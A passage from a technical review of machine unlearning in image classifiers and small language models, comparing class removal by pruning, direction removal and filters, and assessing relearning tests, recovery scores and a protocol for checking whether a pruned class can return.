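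DELETE's 94.97% can't be compared directly with the 86.40% that Wang and colleagues got from pruning. Their 20-layer ResNet has roughly a fortieth as many weights as DELETE's ResNet-18, and they trained it using simulated federated learning. Before any unlearning, it scored 83.33% on the retained classes, while the ResNet-18 scored 94.65%. After unlearning, the pruned network scored 0.07 points above its retrained reference, and DELETE scored 0.22 points below its own. Differences this small, from separate experiments, don't show that either method is better.

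Dehghani and colleagues did not include channel pruning, so their table can't settle the comparison directly.

### Sparsity as an aid to unlearning

In 2023, Jia and colleagues combined pruning with gradient-based unlearning to test whether unlearning is easier in a network with few nonzero weights. They set the smallest 95% of a ResNet-18's weights to zero, then ran each unlearning method on the network that remained. Their pruning didn't target any class, and it masked weights instead of deleting channels.

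In the next table, forget accuracy is measured on training pictures of the removed class, while retained accuracy is measured on test pictures, as usual. "Full" means the network without masking.

| Method | Forget, full | Forget, 95% zeros | Retained, full | Retained, 95% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 94.83% | 91.80% |
| Fine-tuning | 77.47% | 26.36% | 94.31% | 94.32% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.92% | 1.91% | 86.64% | 82.58% |
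| Fisher | 20.07% | 5.17% | 94.18% | 94.04% |
| Influence unlearning | 12.18% | 0.53% | 91.42% | 90.76% |

Every approximate method forgot more in the sparse network. Gradient ascent paid for this with four points of retained accuracy, while the others lost less than one. For gradient ascent, Jia and colleagues also derived a bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights when the network has to forget one picture:

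e(m) = O(η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ · σ(m)).

Here t is the number of training steps, m marks the weights that remain, θₜ − θ₀ is how far training moved them, and σ(m) measures the steepest curvature among them. Masking a weight removes its contribution to θₜ − θ₀ and may lower the curvature, so the bound shrinks. The experiments are better evidence, because a smaller bound doesn't guarantee that the distance it limits is smaller, and the argument covers one picture rather than a whole class.

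Jia and colleagues preferred pruning rules that depend as little as possible on the pictures to be forgotten. When they pruned in repeated rounds of training that included those pictures, sparsity no longer helped the network forget. TF-IDF pruning instead uses truck pictures to decide what to remove. This need not be a mistake, because it aims to remove truck channels rather than prepare the network for a second method.

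Jia and colleagues also proposed penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values during fine-tuning, so that the network becomes sparser while it forgets. Tai and colleagues later ran this method before pruning a ResNet-18. It took only 805 seconds, but retained accuracy ended at 89.84%, more than four points below the retrained and pruned reference.

Dehghani and colleagues got a very different result from the one in the fine-tuning row, using the same type of network and dataset. Fine-tuning reduced forget accuracy to 0% in their experiment, but in Jia and colleagues' experiment the full network still recognised 77% of the forget pictures after fine-tuning. Part of the gap may come from using training pictures instead of test pictures, but the length of training and the learning rate probably matter more. Jia and colleagues used only a few passes through the data, whereas *Efficient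 Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* uses 100. "Fine-tuning" can thus mean a brief adjustment or substantial retraining, and a cost comparison is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which.

### Removing a direction instead of a channel

A layer may represent trucks through a combination of channels, such as wheels and flat sides without windows, even if no single channel is specific to them. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, remove such combinations with a method called DAMP. It first averages the features of each class to get a typical feature vector μ. From the truck vector it subtracts everything that a combination of the retained vectors can reproduce, and scales what is left to length one:

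d = μ_f − RR⁺μ_f, q = d/‖d‖.

The columns of R are the retained vectors, and R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R. The vector q is the direction that only trucks use, at least on average. DAMP then changes the weights W of the next layer to

W′ = W(I − α · qqᵀ).

The next layer's response to input along q is multiplied by 1 − α, and its response to anything perpendicular to q stays the same. If each channel supplied one number and q pointed along channel 41, α = 1 would set all the weights that read channel 41 to zero. Masking a channel's output is therefore a special case of this method, in which q lines up with a single channel.

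The strength α is (2a − 1) · ℓ/L, with negative values set to zero. Here ℓ is the stage, L is the number of stages and a is the accuracy of a simple classifier that separates trucks from other pictures at that stage. With five stages, an accuracy of 80% at the second gives α = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. DAMP makes small changes to early layers, which many classes share, and larger ones near the output. It needs pictures of all the classes to calculate the directions, but it doesn't require gradient steps on the network or fine-tuning.

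On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, DAMP reduced forget accuracy to 0% and kept 86.20% accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 85.96% for retraining. Random relabelling kept 86.32%, while SalUn kept only 63.96% and gradient ascent 59.08%. SalUn lost 22 points here but only one in Dehghani and colleagues' experiments, so rankings of these methods depend heavily on the settings. DAMP did poorly when Hatami and colleagues removed 5% of the classes of Tiny ImageNet from a small five-layer network. Retained accuracy fell to 34.68%, compared with 54.69% for retraining. They didn't compare DAMP with channel pruning.

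DAMP also offers weaker protection than deletion against someone trying to recover the old weights. If α is below 1, the change has an exact inverse:

W = W′(I + [α/(1 − α)] · qqᵀ).

With five stages, α can't exceed 0.8 in the first four. The layers before the first edit are unchanged, so someone with the original training images could in principle recalculate the first direction and its strength, restore that layer and continue to the next. No formula can restore a layer this way if α = 1 or a channel has been deleted.

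### A filter that leaves the network intact

The option that takes the least computation is to leave the original network unchanged and add a filter that blocks the class. *FedUP* (Nan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) inserts a small filter between the layers that compute features and the final classifier. The filter compresses the features to 32 numbers and expands them again. In a federated system, each device groups similar features, averages each group, adds noise and uploads the results. The server trains only the filter, giving equal weight to the classifier's error on the filtered features and to how much the filter changes them. To remove a class, the method spreads that class's features over several other labels, much as random relabelling does with pictures.

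With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the filter reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept 71% accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 72% for retraining. It took 6.33 seconds, while retraining took 935.54 seconds and the next fastest method took 151.21. Communication fell from 1,538 megabytes to 11.5. The times may come from removing one device's data rather than a class, because the timing comparison includes several methods that Nan and colleagues otherwise tested only on that task.

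Taking the filter out restores the original network exactly. This helps an operator who wants to block the truck class while deciding whether to remove it permanently. The filter would be useless in a released model, because anyone with the file could take it out too.

### What each method needs

An operator can use a method, however fast, only if they have the pictures it needs. TF-IDF pruning needs pictures of every class for scoring and pictures of the retained classes for fine-tuning. Random relabelling, SCRUB and SalUn also normally use pictures of both the removed and retained classes. Gradient ascent can run on pictures of the removed class alone, but then nothing protects the other classes. Plain fine-tuning and the Fisher step, as Wang and colleagues write it, need only pictures of the retained classes.

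If the operator has already deleted the truck pictures in response to an erasure request, they can't score the channels unless they saved the table of average activations beforehand. It may be sensible to unlearn the class first and delete the pictures afterwards, if the law allows the delay.

### Whether permanence costs accuracy

One would expect pruning to remove a class permanently but reduce accuracy on the others. The 2023 survey *Machine Unlearning* objects that Wang and colleagues' method harms the network's performance because pruning the parameters of one class also leaves those of other classes incomplete. The objection is right immediately after pruning, when accuracy on the retained classes can fall to chance.

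After enough fine-tuning, pruning loses almost no accuracy. In Gong and colleagues' nine comparisons, it ended closer to retraining than the faster methods did. The main drawbacks are the training time and the need for retained pictures. Without fine-tuning, the loss of accuracy is severe. DAMP and dampening don't use fine-tuning either but are likely to keep far more accuracy, although they too use retained pictures to decide what to change.

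The answer is less certain when time is short. Selective Synaptic Dampening took 22 seconds to produce a network with 89.30% retained accuracy. The fairest comparison would be the TF-IDF-pruned network's accuracy after 22 seconds of fine-tuning, which Gong and colleagues don't report. They also don't report results for an unpruned network fine-tuned for the same 873 seconds. Dehghani and colleagues' results suggest that such a network might also have reached 0% forget accuracy with little loss of accuracy on the other classes. If so, fine-tuning alone would give the same accuracy, and deleting the channels would be worthwhile only if it made the class harder to bring back.

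## Testing whether a forgotten class can be relearned

The surest way to find out whether a classifier can relearn to recognize trucks is to retrain it. Several tests do this, and they differ in how many truck pictures they use and how much of the network they retrain. Researchers developed them mostly on unpruned networks, but the tests also work on pruned ones.

### How a class can leave the answers and stay in the features

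The last layer scores each class by multiplying that class's row of weights by the features from the layers below. Suppose a truck picture has the features (3, 1), the truck row is (1, 0) and the car row is (0, 1). Truck scores 3 and car scores 1, so the network predicts "truck". If unlearning changes the truck row to (−1, 0), truck scores −3 and the network predicts "car". A car picture with the features (1, 3) is still classified as a car. Forget accuracy is now 0% and retained accuracy hasn't changed, but the lower layers compute the same features for trucks as before.

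According to *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, many gradient-based methods mainly change the final layer and leave the forgotten class's features clustered. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class form a tight cluster around their average, and the final layer's row of weights for that class points in the same direction as the average. After unlearning, the rows for the retained classes still matched their averages, but the row for the forgotten class pointed away from its own. During random relabelling, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to almost zero within the first few steps, while the features of the forgotten pictures stayed clustered throughout.

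The paper also compares unlearning in the whole network with unlearning in only the last layer. A ResNet-18 that continued training on the retained classes of CIFAR-10, with all its weights free to change, still classified 47.67% of the forgotten class correctly. When only the last layer could change, that figure was zero, and accuracy on the retained classes was only one percentage point lower. Measured by forget accuracy, training only the last layer therefore produced more forgetting, even though it left the network's features unchanged.

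Changes to the last layer alone can make a class seem forgotten. Setting each row of that layer's weights to the average features of its class prevents this, because the row then changes only when those features do. With this restriction, random relabelling left a forget accuracy of 80.70%, compared with 0% without it, so nearly all of its apparent forgetting had come from the last layer. Noise injection did much better under the restriction, with a forget accuracy of 12.91% and a retained accuracy of 91.79%.

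A class can be hidden in a pruned network in the same way, because fine-tuning on the retained classes suppresses the truck row no matter which channels the operator deleted.

### Relearning with the last layer alone

If truck pictures still form a cluster, training a new truck row in the last layer may be enough to relearn the class. A linear probe, the kind of test Cai and colleagues used, checks this by training a new last layer on labelled pictures of every class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that probes on CIFAR-10 recognised 92.49% of the forgotten class after random relabelling, 74.79% after SCRUB and 67.09% after Negative Gradient+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget pictures with ordinary training on the retained ones. The figure for the retrained reference was 77.35%.

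A probe trained on thousands of labelled truck pictures largely measures how useful the features are for learning a new class. A weaker test can be more informative because it leaves less room for learning the class afresh. A classifier that gives each picture the label of the nearest class average separated the networks better than the probe did. It recognised 47.06% of the forgotten class in the retrained reference, 80.25% after random relabelling and 93.70% after SalUn.

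Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, use only five truck pictures and no gradient steps. Their test averages the features of the five pictures to get a vector p, and mixes its direction into the existing truck row w:

w_new = α · p/‖p‖ + (1 − α) · w.

The test treats the bias the same way. It sets α, a number between 0 and 1, so that accuracy on the retained training pictures falls by no more than one percentage point. The network's owner would then be unlikely to notice the change.

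On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this brought accuracy on the forgotten training pictures to 83.84% after DELETE and 95.34% after SalUn, both of which had reduced it to 0%. In the retrained reference model, it reached 58.70%. Among the existing methods, accuracy stayed lowest after gradient ascent, at 2.54%, but that method had lowered test accuracy on the retained classes from 93.98% to 81.37%. Ha and colleagues also tried a single pass of ordinary fine-tuning on a few forgotten pictures. This mostly failed to bring the class back, so using it as the only test would have led to the wrong conclusion that the class was gone.

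The defence against the five-picture test is a penalty during unlearning on the average similarity between the features of different truck pictures, which breaks up the cluster. The test recovered only 0.24% of the class with the penalty, compared with 99.70% without it, and retained test accuracy was about 94% in both cases. This is good evidence that the test relies on the cluster. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because someone with thousands of truck pictures could train a classifier that doesn't depend on a single average. A small cluster also survived when the defence was added to SalUn, and five randomly chosen pictures would probably miss it.

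Dehghani and colleagues use random lists of numbers instead of real pictures. Their test feeds these lists to the last layer as if they were features. For each retained class, it collects 500,000 lists that the layer assigns to that class. It keeps the label on the 500 that the layer classifies most confidently and changes the label to "truck" on the 500 that it classifies least confidently. The test then trains only the last layer on the resulting 9,000 examples. Generating the examples for CIFAR-10 takes one or two seconds on a single graphics card.

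An unlearned network can relearn trucks from random numbers because the lists it classifies with low confidence lie near the boundaries between classes, where it often places real truck pictures too. Bad Teacher, for example, trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the forget pictures. Afterwards, the network's average confidence was 0.26 on forgotten pictures and 0.96 on retained pictures that it labelled correctly.

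The mathematics of one gradient step gives a more exact condition. Let s be a random list labelled "truck", z the features of a real truck picture and η the learning rate. If the network gives s the probability p_truck of being a truck and p_j of belonging to a retained class j, the step adds η(1 − p_truck)s to the truck row and subtracts ηp_j s from the row of class j. On the real picture, the lead of "truck" over class j therefore grows by

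η · (1 − p_truck + p_j) · (s·z).

With η = 0.01, p_truck = 0.02, p_j = 0.30 and s·z = 4, the lead grows by about 0.05. The middle factor is never negative, so the step increases the lead whenever the random list points partly in the same direction as the real truck features.

This explains how relearning can begin, but not how far it will go. Dehghani and colleagues measured the average alignment between the random lists and the real features. It was negative for the retrained reference in all ten classes, yet the reference still relearned part of each class. The formula covers only a single step and leaves out the training on the retained examples.

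### Scoring the recovery

A network that answers "truck" to every picture has a forget accuracy of 100% and is useless. A measure of relearning therefore has to take account of the retained classes too. With accuracies written as fractions, Dehghani and colleagues define

R_r = 1 − max(0, fall in retained accuracy)

R_f = max(0, rise in forget accuracy)

relearning score = 2 · R_r · R_f / (R_r + R_f).

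The score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, so it is low if either is low. It ranges from 0, when the network does not relearn the class at all, to 1, when it relearns the class completely without getting worse at the other classes.

Before the test, DELETE performed almost as well as the retrained reference. Averaged over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the test with random lists lowered DELETE's retained accuracy from 94.97% to 90.82% and raised its forget accuracy from 0% to 95.19%. This gives R_r = 1 − 0.0415 = 0.9585 and R_f = 0.9519, for a score of about 0.96. The retrained reference's retained accuracy fell from 95.19% to 92.42% and its forget accuracy rose from 0% to 32.72%, for a score of about 0.49.

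The reference model was never trained on the class, so its 0.49 must come from features it learned from the other nine classes. Only the excess over the reference, here about 0.47, is evidence that DELETE left knowledge of the class behind.

The next table gives the same calculation for other methods. Its scores come from the mean accuracies, while the paper's tables give the highest score among the ten classes, which is 0.97 for DELETE and 0.69 for the reference.

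| Method | Retained, before and after | Forget, before and after | Score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 95.19% → 92.42% | 0% → 32.72% | 0.49 | – |
| Negative Gradient+ | 88.56% → 86.32% | 0.01% → 23.07% | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuning only | 94.73% → 93.26% | 0% → 31.98% | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| SCRUB | 94.30% → 91.05% | 0% → 33.18% | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Negative gradient | 90.12% → 89.20% | 7.52% → 56.76% | 0.66 | +0.17 |
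| Boundary Shrink | 92.03% → 91.10% | 12.98% → 70.48% | 0.73 | +0.24 |
| SalUn | 94.21% → 89.56% | 8.41% → 80.92% | 0.82 | +0.33 |
| Bad Teacher | 92.36% → 88.15% | 1.13% → 96.24% | 0.95 | +0.46 |
| DELETE | 94.97% → 90.82% | 0% → 95.19% | 0.96 | +0.47 |

Gradient-based methods differ in how much of the forgotten class can be relearned. SCRUB and Negative Gradient+ were among the most resistant, and plain fine-tuning did about as well as SCRUB. Before the test, DELETE and SCRUB both had a forget accuracy of 0%, and their retained accuracies were less than a point apart, but the test brought back 95% of the class with DELETE and 33% with SCRUB. Negative Gradient+ had the lowest recovery, but its retained accuracy was more than six points below the reference before the test.

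The reference must have forgotten the same class as the network under test, because some classes are much easier to learn for a network that already knows the others. The reference scored 0.22 for cars and 0.69 for deer, so a score of 0.60 would be suspicious for cars but not for deer. For trucks, the reference scored 0.36, SCRUB 0.42, Negative Gradient+ 0.46 and DELETE 0.96.

The score can also be misleading, so it is best to report the accuracies beside it. If the class returned completely but retained accuracy fell by 50 points, the score would still be 0.67. A method can also get a better score because it forgot less to begin with. Boundary Shrink left a forget accuracy of about 13%, so the test could raise it by at most 87 points, whereas DELETE's could rise by the full 100. The score also leaves out any damage done to the retained classes before the test.

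### How far the results carry over

The methods rank differently by ease of reversal on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the test with random lists raised mean forget accuracy to 75.00% after SCRUB and 69.30% after Negative Gradient+, above the retrained reference's 46.70%. SalUn, which was among the easier methods to reverse on CIFAR-10, ended at 35.70%, below the reference. An operator should therefore test the actual network instead of relying on a method's results on another dataset.

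Deleting the output of the forgotten class gives little protection against relearning. Dehghani and colleagues replaced the output row for horses with random weights and repeated the test. Forget accuracy after DELETE was 94.9% with the released row and 95.1% with the random one. In the retrained reference, it rose from 37.7% to 48.8%. SCRUB was an exception, with forget accuracy falling from 35.9% to 17.3%.

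A failed attempt at relearning doesn't prove that the class is gone. When DELETE removed five classes of CIFAR-100 at once, the random lists recovered nothing, but the prototype test, which used five real pictures per class, brought accuracy on the forgotten classes to 39%. The random lists work less well with several classes because nothing indicates which list should get which forgotten label.

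Recovery figures are also hard to compare between studies. The five-picture test recovered an average of 10.51% of the forgotten class in Dehghani and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 reference, whereas Ha and colleagues found 58.70% in theirs. Differences in training procedure, α and class could all contribute. Within Dehghani and colleagues' networks, recovery still varied widely between unlearning methods, at 1.39% for SCRUB and 75.94% for DELETE.

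Ha and colleagues reject the retrained reference as the standard. They argue that people often want a class removed so that the network can't recognise it, and then it doesn't matter whether recognition returns through old knowledge or through generally useful features. Someone who wants their face removed from a recognition system gains little from learning that a retrained network would also identify them after five photographs.

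This objection is right that the reference can be misused, but the reference is still needed. The total recovery measures how exposed the person still is, and the excess measures how much of that exposure the unlearning method could have avoided by matching retraining, so it makes sense to report both. A method can also do better than the reference, as the one that breaks up the cluster did on the five-picture test.

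### Retraining the whole network

Tests that change only the last layer can't find knowledge that is scrambled before it reaches that layer. Fine-tuning all the weights might restore it, sometimes without using any of the forgotten pictures. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made it forget 500 unusual aeroplane pictures. They chose unusual ones because a network retrained without a set of ordinary aeroplane pictures still labels them correctly, which leaves nothing to relearn.

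After unlearning, the networks recognised about half of the 500 forgotten pictures, much like the retrained reference. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned them for ten passes on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% after SCRUB, random relabelling and several other methods, while the reference stayed just under 50%. The unlearned networks' weights therefore still held information about the forgotten pictures, and training on other pictures could restore the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on pictures that the network had never trained on restored somewhat less of it.

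This doesn't mean that training on frogs and cars would bring back a whole class of trucks, because the retained data here still included 4,500 other aeroplanes, so the network kept being trained to output "aeroplane". Without any truck pictures, the same fine-tuning would suppress the truck output, though it could still revive truck features in the lower layers. An operator can check for revived features by running a last-layer test before and after fine-tuning on the retained classes.

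Resistance to relearning went with distance from the original weights. If θ₀ is the original network and θ the unlearned one, the distance is

‖θ − θ₀‖ = √[Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²],

with the sum running over all the weights. SCRUB and random relabelling moved the weights only a little and were easy to reverse. Methods that fine-tune with a penalty on large weights moved them further and resisted better. Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. For methods that were easy to reverse, such as SCRUB, accuracy stayed high all the way from one network to the other. For the retrained reference it collapsed in between. They found distance the more reliable guide of the two.

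They then increased the distance deliberately, either by adding random noise to every weight before fine-tuning or by rewarding distance during training. Both methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones, which suggests that distance contributes to the resistance. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

Distance alone can't guarantee resistance to relearning, though. Doubling all the weights of a filter that feeds into batch normalisation moves the network a long way but leaves its output almost unchanged. If deleted weights are counted as zeros, pruning a tenth of the weights, of average size, moves the network by about 32% (√0.1) of the length of its original weight vector. All of that distance comes from the deleted weights, because the others don't change until fine-tuning starts, so it may offer less protection than the same distance spread over the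 whole network.

Language models show a similar pattern, and they also show how easily a ruined model can be mistaken for one that has forgotten. Xu and colleagues define reversibility by comparing relearned performance with the original, and they also test whether unlearning damages retained knowledge. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive removal requests on the language model Yi-6B. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget data and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retained data. Brief training on the forget data restored these accuracies to 80.0% and 65.0%, so the near-total collapse was reversible. With a learning rate six times as high, both accuracies fell to zero and relearning raised them only to about 2%, so the forgetting was irreversible, but the model had also lost the knowledge it was meant to retain.

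The features showed some sign of this difference before relearning began. By the paper's measure, they had moved an average distance of 133 in the model that didn't recover and about 12 in the one that did.

An operator wants forgetting that is irreversible and leaves the retained knowledge intact. Xu and colleagues found only a case they call "seemingly irreversible". A method that updates selected weights lowered accuracy on the forget data from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning raised it only to 31.5%. But that relearning used unrelated data, whereas in their main experiments as little as a tenth of the forget data restored performance. The method also lowered accuracy on the retained data by 14 points.

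Their definition doesn't compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget data, because retraining a large language model takes too much compute. They also measure recovery on the forget data, which in many runs is the data the model has just relearned from, so some of the apparent recovery could be new learning. Image classifiers are small enough to avoid both problems.

### A protocol for a pruned network

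The control for a pruned network should have the same pruned shape but be trained without the forgotten class. For the 20-layer ResNet with 5% of its channels removed, the control has layers of 15, 30 and 61 channels and is trained from random weights on the nine retained classes. A control of the original size would have more capacity, so the pruned network might relearn trucks more slowly just because it is smaller. The two networks should also have similar accuracy on the retained classes before the test begins.

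Training the control takes about as long as the retraining that pruning was meant to avoid, so it makes most sense to test a pruning method on a few classes before adopting it, and to repeat the test for removals where a mistake would be serious.

Before relearning, the operator gives both networks a new truck output with the same starting weights, so that the old row neither helps nor hurts relearning. Both networks then train for the same number of steps on the same truck pictures, mixed with the same retained pictures in the same order. The operator should try the same short list of learning rates on both networks and report the best result for each, because someone trying to recover the class would look for a rate that works well.

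The number of truck pictures should cover the different claims that people make about permanence. A reasonable set of tests for CIFAR-10 would be:

| Truck pictures | What the test changes | What recovery beyond the control would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Last layer, using random lists | The released network is enough to bring trucks back |
| 5 | Truck row only | Truck pictures still form a cluster |
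| 20 | All weights | A small update reverses the removal |
| 500 | All weights | The network has a head start with moderate data |
| 5,000 | All weights | The head start lasts even with the full original data |

The operator should record forget and retained accuracy about every ten steps, on test pictures not used for relearning, and publish the whole curve, because the final accuracy alone can hide a large difference in relearning speed. Suppose both networks reach 85% on trucks after 2,000 steps, but the pruned one passes 50% after 20 steps and the control after 400. Anyone who saw only the final accuracy would conclude that the removal had worked, although the pruned network reached 50% twenty times as fast. The relearning score can summarise any point on the curve, provided that the control's score for the same point is reported with it.

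CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures of trucks, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from the choice of test pictures alone. Accuracy also varies with the starting weights and the relearning pictures. Running each network at least three times, with new relearning pictures each time, would show whether a gap between the curves is larger than this variation.

If the pruned network relearns trucks faster than the control, it has kept some knowledge of them. If the curves overlap, the test has detected no remaining knowledge at that budget. If the pruned network is slower, it may have become worse at learning anything new. The operator can check this by training both networks on a class neither has seen, such as the tractors in CIFAR-100. If the pruned network lags behind the control as much on tractors as on trucks, its slowness with trucks is a sign of general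 damage.

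## What happened when pruned networks were retrained

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a relearning test on an image classifier that lost a class through channel deletion. The nearest evidence comes from language models with masked neurons and image networks with randomly deleted filters. Both recovered well after training on plenty of labelled data, but these results don't show how quickly a classifier would relearn a deleted class, such as trucks, from a few pictures.

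### What the class-pruning papers measured

Wang and colleagues measured training time, accuracy and the success of a membership test. In this test, an attacker uses a network's output to guess whether the network was trained on a particular picture. This can work because networks are often more confident about pictures they were trained on.

They ran the attack on four networks after removing aeroplanes, trucks or both from CIFAR-10. Its success rate differed from the rate on the retrained reference by between 0.28 and 0.63 percentage points, which they took as a sign that little information about the class remained. But they published only the differences, not the success rates. If the attack did no better than guessing on either the pruned network or the reference, a small difference would show only that the attack was weak. The success rate on the unpruned network would have helped to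 rule this out.

Even a strong membership test can't show whether a network could relearn a class. The test relies on differences between the truck pictures in the training set and other truck pictures, whereas recognising trucks depends on what all of them have in common. Suppose an unlearned network labels every truck as a car with 70% confidence, whether or not it trained on the picture. An attacker can only guess which pictures were in the training set, yet the network's truck features may still form the kind of cluster that Ha and colleagues used five pictures to turn back into a class.

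Gong and colleagues' version of the attack relies on the network's confidence in the forgotten class. After long fine-tuning without trucks, that confidence is probably close to zero for every truck picture, so it gives the attack little information about which ones were in the training data. Xiao and colleagues, who also used a membership test on pruned networks, warn that it is a fragile way to evaluate unlearning.

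Wang and colleagues did not test relearning. After pruning, they trained only on the retained classes, and forget accuracy stayed at 0% in all sixteen networks. This is some evidence that a network doesn't recover the removed class without training on it. But this fine-tuning also suppresses the truck output, so one would expect the same result even if most of the truck features had survived.

Later pruning work by Tai and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues uses similar measures. Gong and colleagues call ordinary pruning irreversible, whereas their own soft pruning leaves part of each filter in place so that the filter can recover. They do not test whether the two methods differ in this way.

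### A language model that recovered in two passes

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned neurons for a chosen concept from three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2), then retrained the models on that concept. Before pruning, they trained each model to find names in text and label them as people, places, organisations or other things. In "Maria flew to Damascus", for example, the model should label "Maria" as a person and "Damascus" as a place. The training set had 14,987 English sentences containing 7,140 place names.

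To remove the concept of place names, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons by how much their average activation on place names differed from their average on other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the model on the naming task for up to eight more passes through the data.

The table gives F1 scores. The place-name column comes from a single run and the others are averages of three.

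| Stage | DistilBERT, all names | DistilBERT, place names | DistilGPT2, chosen neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 passes | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 passes | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 passes | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

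When Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for people's names from DistilBERT, the model's F1 score on those names fell from 0.965 to 0.020. After two passes of retraining, it was back at 0.947.

### Where the concept reappeared

Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining to find out which ones now represented the concept. They gave the top hundred neurons a "saliency" of 1 and each successive hundred a lower score. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer, layer 6, held 22% of the neurons with a saliency above 0.5. After retraining it held 9%, while layer 4's share had risen from 14% to 20%. They concluded that the concept had moved towards the middle of the network.

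Some of this shift toward earlier layers probably comes from the procedure. Saliency ranks a model's neurons against each other, so some neurons always rank highest. The pruning removed the top half of the ranking, and about 41% of those neurons were in the last two layers. If the pruned neurons stayed off, most of the neurons available to relearn place names were in earlier layers. The share of salient neurons in earlier layers would then have risen even if every surviving neuron had been equally likely to take over. After retraining, the most salient neurons of all were still in the later layers.

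The figures for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret because two published tables conflict. Before pruning, the last layer contained 26% of the salient neurons according to one table and 7% according to the other.

One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most strongly to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two retraining passes, the five words it responded to most strongly included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, "Bronze" was back in the top five, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The neuron had come to respond to words connected with places, while keeping part of its original response.

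Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons like this one were "primed" to relearn the concept because they already responded to related words. They tested this by comparing the meanings of each neuron's top words before and after, and found that the meanings tended to be highly similar in neurons that had relearned place names. They caution that the exact relationship is unclear, and there are exceptions. Another neuron's top words changed from "106", "Homer" and "Says" to "Aires", "Lumpur" and "Hampshire", which have no obvious connection with the earlier words.

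If priming does occur, it would be a problem for an operator who deletes truck channels. The channels most likely to relearn trucks would be those that respond to cars, wheels and outlines, which the operator has to keep for the other classes.

### Whether the pruned neurons stayed off

Lo and colleagues masked the neurons instead of deleting them, and they don't say whether the weights stayed at zero during retraining. Wang and colleagues say they exclude pruned weights from the gradient calculation.

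Lo and colleagues' paper gives conflicting evidence about whether pruned neurons stayed off during retraining. Some figures show them as inactive afterward, which suggests that they did. But the published algorithm allows pruned neurons to be among those that relearn the concept, which would be impossible if their weights couldn't change. These models use GELU, so a neuron with zeroed incoming weights can start learning again unless its outgoing weights are also zero.

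If the pruned neurons started learning again, the models could use all their neurons during retraining, and the experiment is weak evidence about deletion. If the pruned neurons stayed off, DistilBERT relearned the task with half its neurons, a much larger cut than the 5% to 15% of channels that Wang and colleagues removed from each layer. A quick check of whether the pruned weights are still zero in the retrained models would show which happened.

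### Relearning or learning from scratch

DistilBERT recovered in two passes through the data, but it had originally learned the task in only three passes through the same data. It might therefore have recovered just as quickly if pruning had removed everything it had learned about the task. Dehghani and colleagues similarly argue that training an image classifier on labelled examples of a forgotten class can build a new region for that class even when little of the old structure remains.

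As a control, Lo and colleagues could have taken DistilBERT before it was trained on the naming task, zeroed the same number of neurons and trained it for two passes. If it had also reached about 0.915, the recovery would have been ordinary learning. Even this control would have had some earlier training on place names, because DistilBERT was pretrained on a large amount of general text. A proper counterpart to the retrained reference would need a language model trained on text without place names, which is hardly practical.

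The pruning also removed far more than the ability to label place names. Place names make up about 30% of the names in the data, so a model that lost only that ability should still have had an overall F1 score of roughly 0.77. DistilBERT's score fell to 0.034, which means it could no longer label people or organisations either. The retraining therefore repaired general damage as well as restoring the concept, and the scores don't show how much of the recovery came from each.

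The DistilGPT2 results raise doubts about whether the method found the right neurons. Removing the chosen neurons lowered the F1 score by 11%, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 51%. Lo and colleagues write that this fits their expectations, because random neurons probably don't capture concepts that matter for the task, but removing such neurons should have done less harm. The model also recovered more slowly after random pruning, which may only reflect the greater damage. They report no random comparison for DistilBERT, so it's unknown whether the choice of neurons mattered there.

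DistilGPT2 also ended well above its original score, at 0.507 compared with 0.434. It evidently hadn't finished learning the task before pruning, and eight more passes would probably have improved it without any pruning.

These problems mostly affect claims about how fast a concept returns and why. The experiment still shows that a language model can perform well on a concept after more training, even when half its neurons, including those that respond most to the concept, have been zeroed. But the retraining used the full task data, so it is closest to giving the truck classifier back all 5,000 training pictures, and it doesn't show what retraining on only twenty pictures would do.

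### Image networks with randomly deleted filters

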